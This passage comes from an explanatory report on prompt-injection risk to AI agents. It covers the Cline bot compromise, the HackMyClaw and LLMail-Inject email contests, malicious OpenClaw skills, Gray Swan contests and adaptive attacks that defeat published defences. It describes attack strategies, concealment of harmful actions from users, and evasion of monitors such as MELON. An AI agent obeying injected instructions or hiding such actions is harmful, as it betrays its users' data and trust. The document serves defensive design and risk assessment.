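where *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. The rate feed and the signing key meet at depth 1, under operations, and have an *F* of 1.75, so the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. That is exactly the cut-off in the example, so the arrow stays. Two equally sensitive resources in the same part of finance meet at depth 3, which gives 1.75/128, or about 0.014, and an arrow between agents whose permissions lie that close together disappears.

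Such a cut-off could have hidden the problem in Cline's case. The bot, the cache and the nightly jobs all belonged to one project. If the company's hierarchy also placed the publishing tokens in that project, the distances would be tiny and the cut-off would remove the decisive arrow. A small project is better off keeping every arrow. It should also include ordinary programs in the graph, since Parisel's graph connects agents and Cline's nightly jobs were plain scripts.

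Parisel calls the method a conservative screen. A path in the graph means influence is possible, but the attacker may still fail to use it.

### Where the maintainers could have broken the chain

| Link | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger to bot | Run the bot only after a maintainer approves the issue | Someone must read every issue first, which is much of the work the bot was meant to save |
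| Bot to cache | Take away the shell and the tools that change files | The bot can't run code to reproduce a bug, but can still read, label and reply |
| Cache to nightly jobs | Build releases without the cache | A few minutes per build |
| Preview tokens to production releases | Publish previews under a separate publisher and package name | Extra accounts, and preview users have to switch |
| Stolen token to npm | Accept releases only from a named GitHub workflow | A one-time change to the release process |
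| Release to users' computers | Turn off automatic updates | Users get fixes later, and the maintainers can't enforce it |

The second and third changes seem the most worthwhile, since a bot that sorts issues hardly needs a shell and a nightly build can take a few minutes longer. Khan recommended both, along with separate names for previews. Cline took the cache out of its publishing jobs on February 9 and removed the bot. Requiring approval protects less than it seems to. Isbarov and colleagues note that the exposure returns whenever a maintainer approves a run, and a busy maintainer may well approve an issue that looks harmless.

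After the attack, Cline adopted npm's trusted publishing, which checks which GitHub workflow a release comes from and doesn't need a stored token. Plate advises maintainers to disable the old tokens too, since a stolen one would otherwise still work. If Cline had taken both steps before February 17, the attacker's token would not have worked.

Trusted publishing would not have helped against a tampered library inside an authorised job, because the release would still come from the right workflow. The package that Endor Labs described in August carried valid proof of its origin. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a flaw in trusted publishing itself. The simplest measure would have been to revoke the right token on February 9, which would have prevented the rogue release even after the theft.

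### Inventory

- Who could write to the agent's inputs: anyone with a GitHub account, by opening an issue.
- What the agent was permitted to do: run commands on a temporary machine, read and change files there, use the web and a restricted GitHub token, and write to the shared build cache. It had no permission to publish.
- What an attacker obtained or could obtain: an npm token, probably by way of the bot, and with it one unauthorised release that users downloaded about 4,000 times. The reach included every Cline release and the computers of those who installed it.
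- How that compares with what the rule predicts: the rule predicts the unauthorised release if the designer computes the reach, while the bot's direct permissions suggest only a stolen API key. The attacker did much less than the reach allowed.

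## HackMyClaw: 6,000 hostile emails and no leaked secret

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval publicly tested OpenClaw, the agent that the rogue Cline release installed. He gave an OpenClaw assistant an email address and a file of secrets, then invited strangers to try to make it leak the file. About 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, but nobody got the secrets.

EchoLeak and the Cline attack are mainly evidence about the damage, *D*. This experiment is evidence about *p*, the probability of a hijack.

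### The assistant and its rules

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through a messaging app. In January, Willison (2026) wrote in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that OpenClaw was two months old and had over 114,000 GitHub stars, which are like bookmarks. He picked it as "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster" because of prompt injection.

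Irarrázaval called his assistant Fiu and ran it on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. About fifteen lines in its prompt told it never to reveal the secrets file, and never to run commands, change its own files or send data out because an email asked it to. Only the prompt enforced these rules. According to the contest's website, HackMyClaw (2026), Fiu could send email but was instructed not to do so without its owner's approval. Irarrázaval, posting on Hacker News as cuchoi, wrote that he left out fancier defences because he wanted to test the model's own resistance.

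Participants could use any technique, language or encoding in an email and could try more than once. They could not attack the server or use any route other than email. Sponsors eventually raised the prize to $1,000.

Fiu had all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. A designer following the equivalence assumption would have acted as if every sender had access to the secrets file and could run commands on Fiu's server.

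### What the senders got

Irarrázaval (2026) gave the first count on February 20, in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. The agent had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days and had not leaked the secret. People posed as administrators, auditors and incident responders, and one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval thought the fake support tickets and impersonated authorities came closer to succeeding than the crude attempts.

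By June there had been more than 6,000 attempts, still without a leak. Toolhalla's *Prompt Injection Deployment Boundary Checklist* (2026), which draws on Irarrázaval's final write-up, reports that nobody got Fiu to send an unauthorised reply either.

The senders did cause other problems. Google suspended Fiu's account for three days because the volume of mail and rapid API calls looked like fraud. Model usage cost more than $500, or about eight cents per email, while strangers could send the emails for free. Some senders included text that made the model provider's API return a refusal, which broke the program that processed the mail. A list of the agent's permissions doesn't cover this kind of damage, because senders can cause it without hijacking the agent.

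After a few hundred attacks, Fiu started to skip emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around email 500, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise". Some people had emailed to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News.

This matters for the result because an ordinary assistant would not know it was in a contest. Fiu at first read its mail in batches, and a Hacker News user, jimrandomh, predicted that the defender would win because the weak attempts in a batch would alert Fiu to the subtle ones. Toolhalla reports that Irarrázaval found that they had. He then gave each email a fresh context, deleted Fiu's memory files before it checked its mail, and reran earlier messages. That answers the objection for the emails he ran this way.

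### What zero successes can show

Zero successes in 6,000 attempts does not mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose every email has the same chance *q* of success, independently of the others. The chance that *n* emails all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the largest *q* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, statisticians conventionally set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

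*q* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For 6,000 failures it gives a 95% upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05% per attempt.

An inbox that receives 100 hostile emails a day receives 36,500 a year. If the true success rate were at the 0.05% bound, about 18 of those would succeed, and one is enough to lose a secret. The chance of at least one leak within 30 days would be about 78%.

The true success rate for such emails may well be far below the bound, but showing that would take more failed attacks. To bring the bound down to one success a year at 100 emails a day, Fiu would have had to withstand 3 × 36,500 = 109,500 attempts. At eight cents each, those would cost about $9,000. That is a lot for a hobby project, but a company that wants to rely on the answer could easily afford it.

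The calculation also overstates the evidence for Fiu's security, because the attempts were not independent. Twenty variations sent by one person in four minutes are closer to one attempt than to twenty. Counting people instead of emails gives 3/2,000, or 0.15% per sender.

### Why the bound does not cover a determined attacker

The rule of three bounds the average success rate of emails like the ones people sent, but an adaptive attacker sends different ones. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 emails came from skilled attackers. Their 60 failures would only put the upper bound for that group at 3/60, or 5% per email. An attacker with a 5% chance per email has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, or more if he learns from his failures.

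Fiu usually didn't reply to failed attempts, because answering everyone would have cost too much, so attackers had little to learn from. Irarrázaval describes most of the attacks as one-off attempts and considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. With unlimited credits, he would have had Fiu answer every message. He would also have tested weaker models, because he thinks the strength of Opus 4.6 is probably why nobody succeeded.

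An attacker may not need replies from the target, though. OpenClaw is open source, Irarrázaval published Fiu's configuration, and Anthropic sold access to the model. Anyone could have built a copy of Fiu, practised on it in private and then sent the real Fiu a single email. David C's point that outsiders must practise on the real system, where defenders may notice them, is much weaker for an agent like this.

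The contest also gave the best attackers little reason to take part. Senders agreed that Irarrázaval could publish their emails, so someone with a reliable method would have risked giving it away for at most $1,000. In March 2026, the researcher veganmosfet reported in *BrokenClaw Part 3* (2026) a method that made OpenClaw run code from an email while using the same model, Opus 4.6.

Finally, the contest counted leaks but not mistakes with legitimate email, so an assistant that dismissed every message would have had a perfect score. Fiu tended to skip emails, which suggests that some of its resistance came from being less useful.

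Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, found the result surprising, though it matched his impression that AI companies' training against injection has made these attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The experiment is good evidence that casual attackers will rarely hijack a strong model by email, but it provides little evidence about skilled attackers.

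### LLMail-Inject: what feedback is worth

An earlier contest, LLMail-Inject, gave attackers much better conditions. Microsoft and its partners ran it in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, using a simulated email assistant. They chose email partly because of EchoLeak-style attacks on real products. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) explains that a participant's email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, the defences failed to detect it, and the model called the email-sending tool with exactly the right contents. In the hardest scenario, those contents included a confidential figure from another message.

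The main phase had 40 levels, one for each combination of four scenarios, two models and five defences. The models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, were much weaker than Opus 4.6. Four of the defences were marking outside text as data, a trained classifier, a second model that judged each email, and a monitor of the first model's internal activity. The fifth combined all four.

Participants knew how the defences worked. They could not see the assistant's answers, but after each submission they learned which hurdles it had passed. There was no penalty for failed attempts.

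Over both phases, about 3,000 of 208,095 different prompts (1.4%) succeeded from start to finish. Some 29,000 prompts triggered the tool, and the defences caught roughly nine in ten of those. Yet each of the top two teams, one of which was a single person, solved 36 levels in the main phase, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, from Microsoft's security response centre (MSRC).

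The best attackers beat 90% of the levels, even though only 1.4% of prompts succeeded. For a designer who wants to know whether an attacker will eventually get in, the 90% is the more relevant figure. HackMyClaw has no comparable figure, because its senders lacked the feedback and months of practice that those attackers had.

The difference between the contests is still partly due to the models. At a 1.4% success rate, Fiu's 6,000 emails would have produced about 86 leaks. Abdelnabi and colleagues later generated 500 new attacks from the strategies that had worked, and only 10 succeeded against the newer GPT-5.2.

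### The same model and a different channel

HackMyClaw's rules left out attacks through skills, the route that has worried OpenClaw's users most. Owners add skills to extend the assistant, and each skill typically combines a program with a written description of how to use it. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, a public registry. One of the most popular skills there lets the agent find and add more skills by itself.

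In March 2026, Zhang, Kang and colleagues tested OpenClaw with ten malicious skills from ClawHub's archive (*VeriGrey*). They started from 74 that security scanners had flagged and picked ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the agent's actions. With Opus 4.6, the model Fiu used, only one of the ten worked as originally written.

The researchers then gave an automated attacker up to 20 runs to revise each skill. It recorded which tools the agent called and rewrote the skill so that the harmful step looked necessary for the user's task. Nine of the ten revised skills worked on Opus 4.6, eight on GPT-5.2 and all ten on Kimi K2.5. In one case, OpenClaw recognised that the skill's description was probably an attack but still ran the attacker's command.

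Ten skills are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten is wide, from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even its lower end is about a thousand times the bound for Fiu's emails.

That comparison changes two things at once, however, because the skills arrived through a different channel and the attacker could watch the agent and revise. Without the revisions, one skill in ten worked, which is a far smaller gap. Nobody ran the same automated attacker against Fiu's inbox. *SkillJect* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which simple injections in skills failed against every model tested on OpenClaw, but an automated, refined version succeeded.

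Other studies better separate the effect of the channel from that of adaptation. *ClawGuard* (2026) compares several existing sets of attacks and finds that injections in web pages and local files mostly fail against strongly trained models, while those in skills and tool descriptions remain highly effective. This is probably because a request buried in a web page looks out of place, whereas a skill is supposed to tell the agent what to do, and an agent that distrusted every skill description couldn't use any skills.

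*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) shows an even simpler reason. Hostile text in a skill's description worked on Claude Opus only 3.3% of the time, but harmful code in the skill's program worked at least 77% of the time on every model tested, because the agents mostly ran the program without inspecting it. Training a model to distrust hostile text can't help much if the model never reads the harmful code.

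The program around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), attempts to plant lasting malicious instructions through skills succeeded 23% to 77% of the time on OpenClaw, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, the rate was 40% on OpenClaw and 13% on NemoClaw, a related agent.

Fiu's resistance to hostile email therefore did not carry over to installed skills. A designer who wants to replace *p* = 1 with a measured success rate needs a separate measurement for each source of text and each kind of attacker.

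The damage side is no better for skills. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated OpenClaw in February and found that skills ran with the agent's full privileges and could write directly to its long-term memory. The agent also needed no approval for destructive operations. MITRE examined four cases:

- Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet, where a visitor could read stored credentials and give the agent orders directly.
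- Researchers published a poisoned skill as a demonstration. Flaws in the registry helped them make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A link to a malicious page could let an attacker change OpenClaw's settings, turn off confirmations and take over the computer after one click.
- A web page with hidden instructions made the agent run a program that planted lasting instructions in its future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands.

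In the first and third cases, the attacker did not have to hide instructions in anything the agent read, so both attacks would still have been possible if the model had resisted every injection.

### Inventory

- Who could write to the agent's inputs: anyone with an email account. The contest's rules excluded every other route, including skills.
- What the agent was permitted to do: read its mail and the secrets file, run commands, change its own files and send email. Only written instructions told it not to misuse these permissions.
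- What an attacker obtained or could obtain: nothing from the secrets file in more than 6,000 attempts, although senders ran up costs and got the account suspended. A successful hijack could have exposed the file and given the attacker use of the server.
- How that compares with what the rule predicts: the rule predicts that any stranger can obtain the file, and none did. As a forecast it was wrong for these senders, but the result doesn't rule out success by a skilled attacker or through an installed skill.

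## Public attack competitions and laboratory tests: how often agents are hijacked

HackMyClaw tested one model against mostly casual senders. Larger contests and the AI companies' own tests give attackers more information and more tries, so they better test the equivalence assumption's premise that whoever writes an agent's input can steer it. Attack success rates range from zero to nearly 100%. Much of that spread comes from what each test counts as an attempt and how much the attacker can learn from a failure.

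### Two public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, has run two large contests with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported on the first in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and over 60,000 (about one in 30) succeeded. The agents called tools, and an attack could count as a success even if the user would have noticed it.

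The second contest dealt only with indirect injection and had a stricter test for success. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Four scenarios belonged to a trial round, so the success rates for each model cover the other 37.

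Each scenario began partway through a conversation, after the user had asked for something harmless. The participant wrote one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and the agent then took a single turn, in which it could call several tools. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant wrote part of a marketing email and tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

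A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then graded the agent's final answer on up to three criteria. One was always concealment, meaning the answer gave no sign of the injection or the harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks.

Concealment matters because users tend to read only the final answer. A user who learns that the assistant has just marked a deadline as read can undo it. But a thief who has already copied a password gains less from staying hidden, so for theft the rate of harmful actions is more relevant than the published success rate, which also requires concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those, for a published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed fewer than a quarter of its harmful actions, so its published rate of 0.5%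 implies that it took them in about 2% of attempts.

### What the contest rates mean

Those two models had the highest and lowest published rates, which differ by a factor of 17. General ability explains little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of hard science questions, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training matters more, and the first contest's results also suggested this.

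Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model. The rate would have fallen if participants had been exhausting a small number of weaknesses. For several models, it rose at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a strategy that worked and participants reused it. One attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

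A constant rate of success doesn't mean that every scenario will eventually be broken, because new successes can come from scenarios that participants have already broken. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario they faced. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios after about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per scenario. In the other 24, no attempt succeeded, even though participants had good information and a cash incentive.

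Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off filters that normally protect their models. But the rates are averages over everyone who took part, and a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average even with less information.

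The rates also look low because practice runs count as attempts. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise, and they asked for judging on only about a quarter of their attempts. A real attacker can practice on a private copy of the agent, as HackMyClaw's senders could have.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally fooled, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who can use the same model can therefore test attacks on it first and send only one that worked. About 0.5% of the tests might succeed, but the email that is sent would have a success rate closer to 50%. At 0.5%, finding one working attack takes 200 attempts on average, or $16 at the eight cents per email that HackMyClaw cost. The true cost is probably higher, since an outsider has to guess what the conversation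 and the tools look like.

Attackers have to practice on a good model, though. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, which anyone can download, succeeded against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models.

### Adaptive attackers against published defences

Developers often add a defence to the model instead of relying on its training alone. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their inventors' own tests, but the team got success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

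Two of the 12 defend against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model misbehave. The other ten defend against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case |
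| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A classifier looks for injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A classifier looks for injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the outside text stops a model from repeating a secret | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

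The automated attacks ran in a loop: a program proposed several texts, scored each by how the target responded, and used the best to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote promising texts. In another, the model that wrote the attacks also learned from the scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as caused by outside text. Given full knowledge of this method, the automated attacker soon wrote texts that triggered the harmful action only in the real run, so the comparison found nothing suspicious.

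The MetaSecAlign results are the clearest evidence that fixed test sets make a defence look stronger than it is. Its developers reported that attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark's fixed set succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues kept the benchmark's agentic setting but searched for their own attacks instead of using the fixed set, and succeeded 96% of the time.

A fixed set contains attacks that worked on some earlier model and then became public. Developers can train a defence on these or similar attacks, so a low success rate may only mean that the defence stops familiar attacks. An attack from a fixed set also doesn't change after it fails. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Researchers who protect image classifiers had found years earlier that training on ready-made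 attacks gave little protection, while generating new attacks throughout training gave some.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search each classifier's confidence that a text was an injection, which an outsider emailing Microsoft's Copilot would not have. They also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and together they broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

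### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the documents describing a new model's testing. The February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that withstood 6,000 emails in HackMyClaw, varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

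Later Claude models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, even for scenarios just like those tested.

A single model can also look better on one test and worse on another. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, point out in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the same system card shows Mythos 5 and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking injections. They criticise Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The most useful test for comparing models is therefore the one whose setup most resembles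 the reader's own agent.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its 2026 contests, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

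Sol fails about 18 times as often as Astra on OpenAI's own test (3.77% against 0.21%), but only about three times as often on Gray Swan's. The causes of this difference are hard to separate, but a model trained against GPT-Red would naturally do best against GPT-Red. The threefold improvement is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

Even that benchmark is a fixed set of attacks. In the version that Dziemian and colleagues built from the 2026 contest, most of the attacks were made on the less robust models, and such attacks seldom work on strong ones. Gray Swan also gives each laboratory the attacks on its own models so that the laboratory can improve those models. A low attack success rate on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate against people who are still trying new attacks. Opus 5's rate on a Gray Swan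 benchmark was 2.0% within 15 attempts, but the set of attacks differed from Astra's, so the two figures don't show which model is safer.

Another OpenAI test used a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, although GPT-Red's indirect attacks on the same model had succeeded less than 4% of the time. Astra looked at the board in about a quarter of runs and never followed the instructions.

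Newer models aren't always more robust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Attacks on GPT-6 Luna therefore succeeded 4.20% of the time, compared with 2.94% in August for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI cautions that its tests change over time, so robustness may not have actually declined. Still, attacks on the free model, which presumably has the most users, succeeded 20 times as often as attacks on Astra.

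### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

This connects a measured success rate to the *p* in *p* × *D*. The formula gives higher values than the tests did:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
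|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Rounding can't explain the gap. Even if Opus 5's single-attempt rate were really 0.15%, the formula would give 2.2%.

The likely reason is that the scenarios differ in difficulty, while the formula assumes they are equally hard. Suppose a test has 30 scenarios, and attacks never work in 29 of them but have a 6% chance per attempt in the last. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 6%/30, or 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded in the weak scenario is about 60%, so the average over all 30 is 60%/30, or 2.0%. These averages match Opus 5's two figures. The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, but the example shows that a few weak ones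 are enough to produce such figures.

In this example, further attempts soon stop helping an attacker who is assigned a random scenario. His average chance of success can never exceed one in 30, or 3.3%, while the formula would predict 33% after 200 attempts. But a real attacker can often choose the scenario, and if he knows which one is weak, he has a 60% chance of success within 15 attempts. A designer who saw only the 2.0% average would badly underestimate the risk.

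An agent that reads thousands of items is in a different position again. Its hostile items come from many people and arrive during many different tasks. If each one lands in a scenario picked at random, the differences in difficulty no longer lower the total, and the formula holds with the average rate. For 1,000 hostile items at 0.2%, it gives

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The formula overstates the danger from repeated attacks on one random task, but it is about right for a busy agent that many people attack in different ways.

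### How often agents meet an attack

Every attempt in the contests and in the laboratories' injection tests was hostile. Most of what a working agent reads is not. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which give the share of test attacks that succeeded and not the probability of a breach in real use. To estimate the number of real hijacks, a designer also needs to know how many items the agent reads, *N*, and the share of them that are hostile, *f*. The expected number of hijacks is

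*N* × *f* × *q*

If an agent reads 1,000 items a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, it encounters about 37 attacks a year. If 0.2% of attacks succeed, the chance of at least one hijack in a year is about 7%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the chance is about 96%. Even the lower rate may be acceptable to a single user but alarming to a company that runs 1,000 such agents, which should expect about 73 hijacks a year.

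The share *f* is much harder to measure than *q*. A scan of the public web for planted instructions would count pages that no agent visits and text that no longer works on any current model, and it would miss private emails and documents. Counts of reported incidents leave out every attack that nobody noticed, and an attack that met the 2026 contest's concealment rule would be easy to miss.

Attackers can also change *f* quickly. Cline's issue bot ran for about six weeks before the first traces of the probable attack. An agent that has received no hostile text may not have been worth attacking yet, and one new permission, such as access to a payment system, could make it a target.

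### Does the premise hold?

One conclusion is that an attacker now usually does not hold the agent's permissions. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 998 of 1,000 attempts against Opus 5 failed, and a casual attacker who sends a single hostile email to an agent running a strong model will most likely get nothing. The Decoder went further, suggesting in a headline that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. Even a successful attack in the 2026 contest produced only one harmful action, which the organisers had chosen in advance, and that is much less than full use of the agent's permissions.

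Security researchers tend to conclude that an attacker who keeps trying can still gain control of an agent's permissions, even if most attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues think a defence that fails against any adaptive attack should not count as robust, even if ordinary attacks rarely succeed. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may read thousands of outside items a day, so even a low hijacking rate is a meaningful risk. They recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

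In practice, the disagreement is about how many attempts the attacker gets and whether he can practise in private. A website that blocks a sender after three failures may limit him to three attempts there, but it can't stop him from first making 200 on his own copy of the agent. If he arrives with an attack that works half the time, setting *p* to one overstates the danger by a factor of two, compared with a factor of about 500 for the casual sender facing Opus 5.

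Even persistent attackers don't always succeed. They failed in 24 of the Opus 4.5 scenarios and succeeded in 13. But a designer can't tell in advance which result a new agent will get. If a hijack could do serious and irreversible harm, it is safer to assume that a persistent attacker will succeed. If the worst outcome is a bad summary that the user will check anyway, a measured hijack rate is a reasonable basis for a decision, provided that it comes from tests on a similar agent by people who could adapt their attacks.

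### Inventory

- Who could write to the agent's inputs: in the 2026 contest, any participant, who controlled one email, file, web page or tool result. In real use, anyone who can write to such a source.
- What the agent was permitted to do: use the tools for its task, such as managing email, changing code and running commands, or operating a web page.
- What an attacker obtained or could obtain: one harmful action chosen in advance, usually hidden from the user, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. At least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios for the most robust model and in all of them for the least robust.
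- How that compares with what the rule predicts: the rule predicts that every attacker succeeds and gains all of the agent's permissions. Most attempts failed, and the successes demonstrated single actions. The prediction comes much closer for attackers who can practise on the same model and choose where to strike.

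## Meta's Rule of Two: limiting which permissions may be combined

A developer who can't rule out a hijack can still limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simple limit of this kind. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it processes untrusted input;
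- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state covers any action with a lasting effect, such as deleting a file or making a payment. A new session starts with a context window that contains none of the text the model read before. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

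### What Meta took from a browser

Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft, as one of two sources for the Rule of Two. Meta broadened the trifecta's third element to include changing state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because a hijacked agent can do worse things than leak data.

The other source is a rule for programmers who work on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. They added it to their documentation, *Chromium Docs*, in 2019, according to Willison (2025). *The Rule Of 2* allows a piece of code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a small mistake can let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory, which may allow an attacker to take over the program. A developer can avoid combining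 all three by rewriting the code in a safer language, running it in a sandbox, or accepting only input that provably comes from a trusted company.

An agent's developer has fewer choices because the language model corresponds to the unsafe language, and there is no safe model to replace it with. Applied directly, Chromium's rule would let an agent have untrusted input or high privilege, but not both. This is close to David C's advice that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote its input. Meta's version is more permissive because it splits privilege into access and action, and lets an agent that reads untrusted input keep one of them.

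The Rule of Two relaxes the equivalence assumption. The designer still assumes that a stranger can steer any agent with property [A], so *p* stays at one, but limits the agent's other permissions to keep the damage *D* tolerable. For example, an assistant may search the user's whole mailbox after reading a stranger's email, provided it can't send or change anything afterwards. In an agent without [A], the designer keeps the attacker's text out and doesn't need to restrict the permissions.

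Following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", as Meta writes, only if ordinary code removes the third property. HackMyClaw's assistant still had [C], because only its prompt restricted it from sending email.

### Meta's examples

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. With all three properties, a spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this, and three other agents that each give up one property:

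| Agent | Gives up | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email-Bot, first version | [A] | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with all other mail |
| Email-Bot, second version | [B] | It has no sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment | Help with the real inbox |
| Email-Bot, third version | [C] | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to strangers |
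| Travel assistant | [C] | The user confirms every booking and payment, and the agent can't open web addresses it has composed itself | Bookings without supervision, and some web pages |
| Research browser | [B] | It runs in a sandbox without the user's logins and gets little private information | Research that needs the user's accounts or files |
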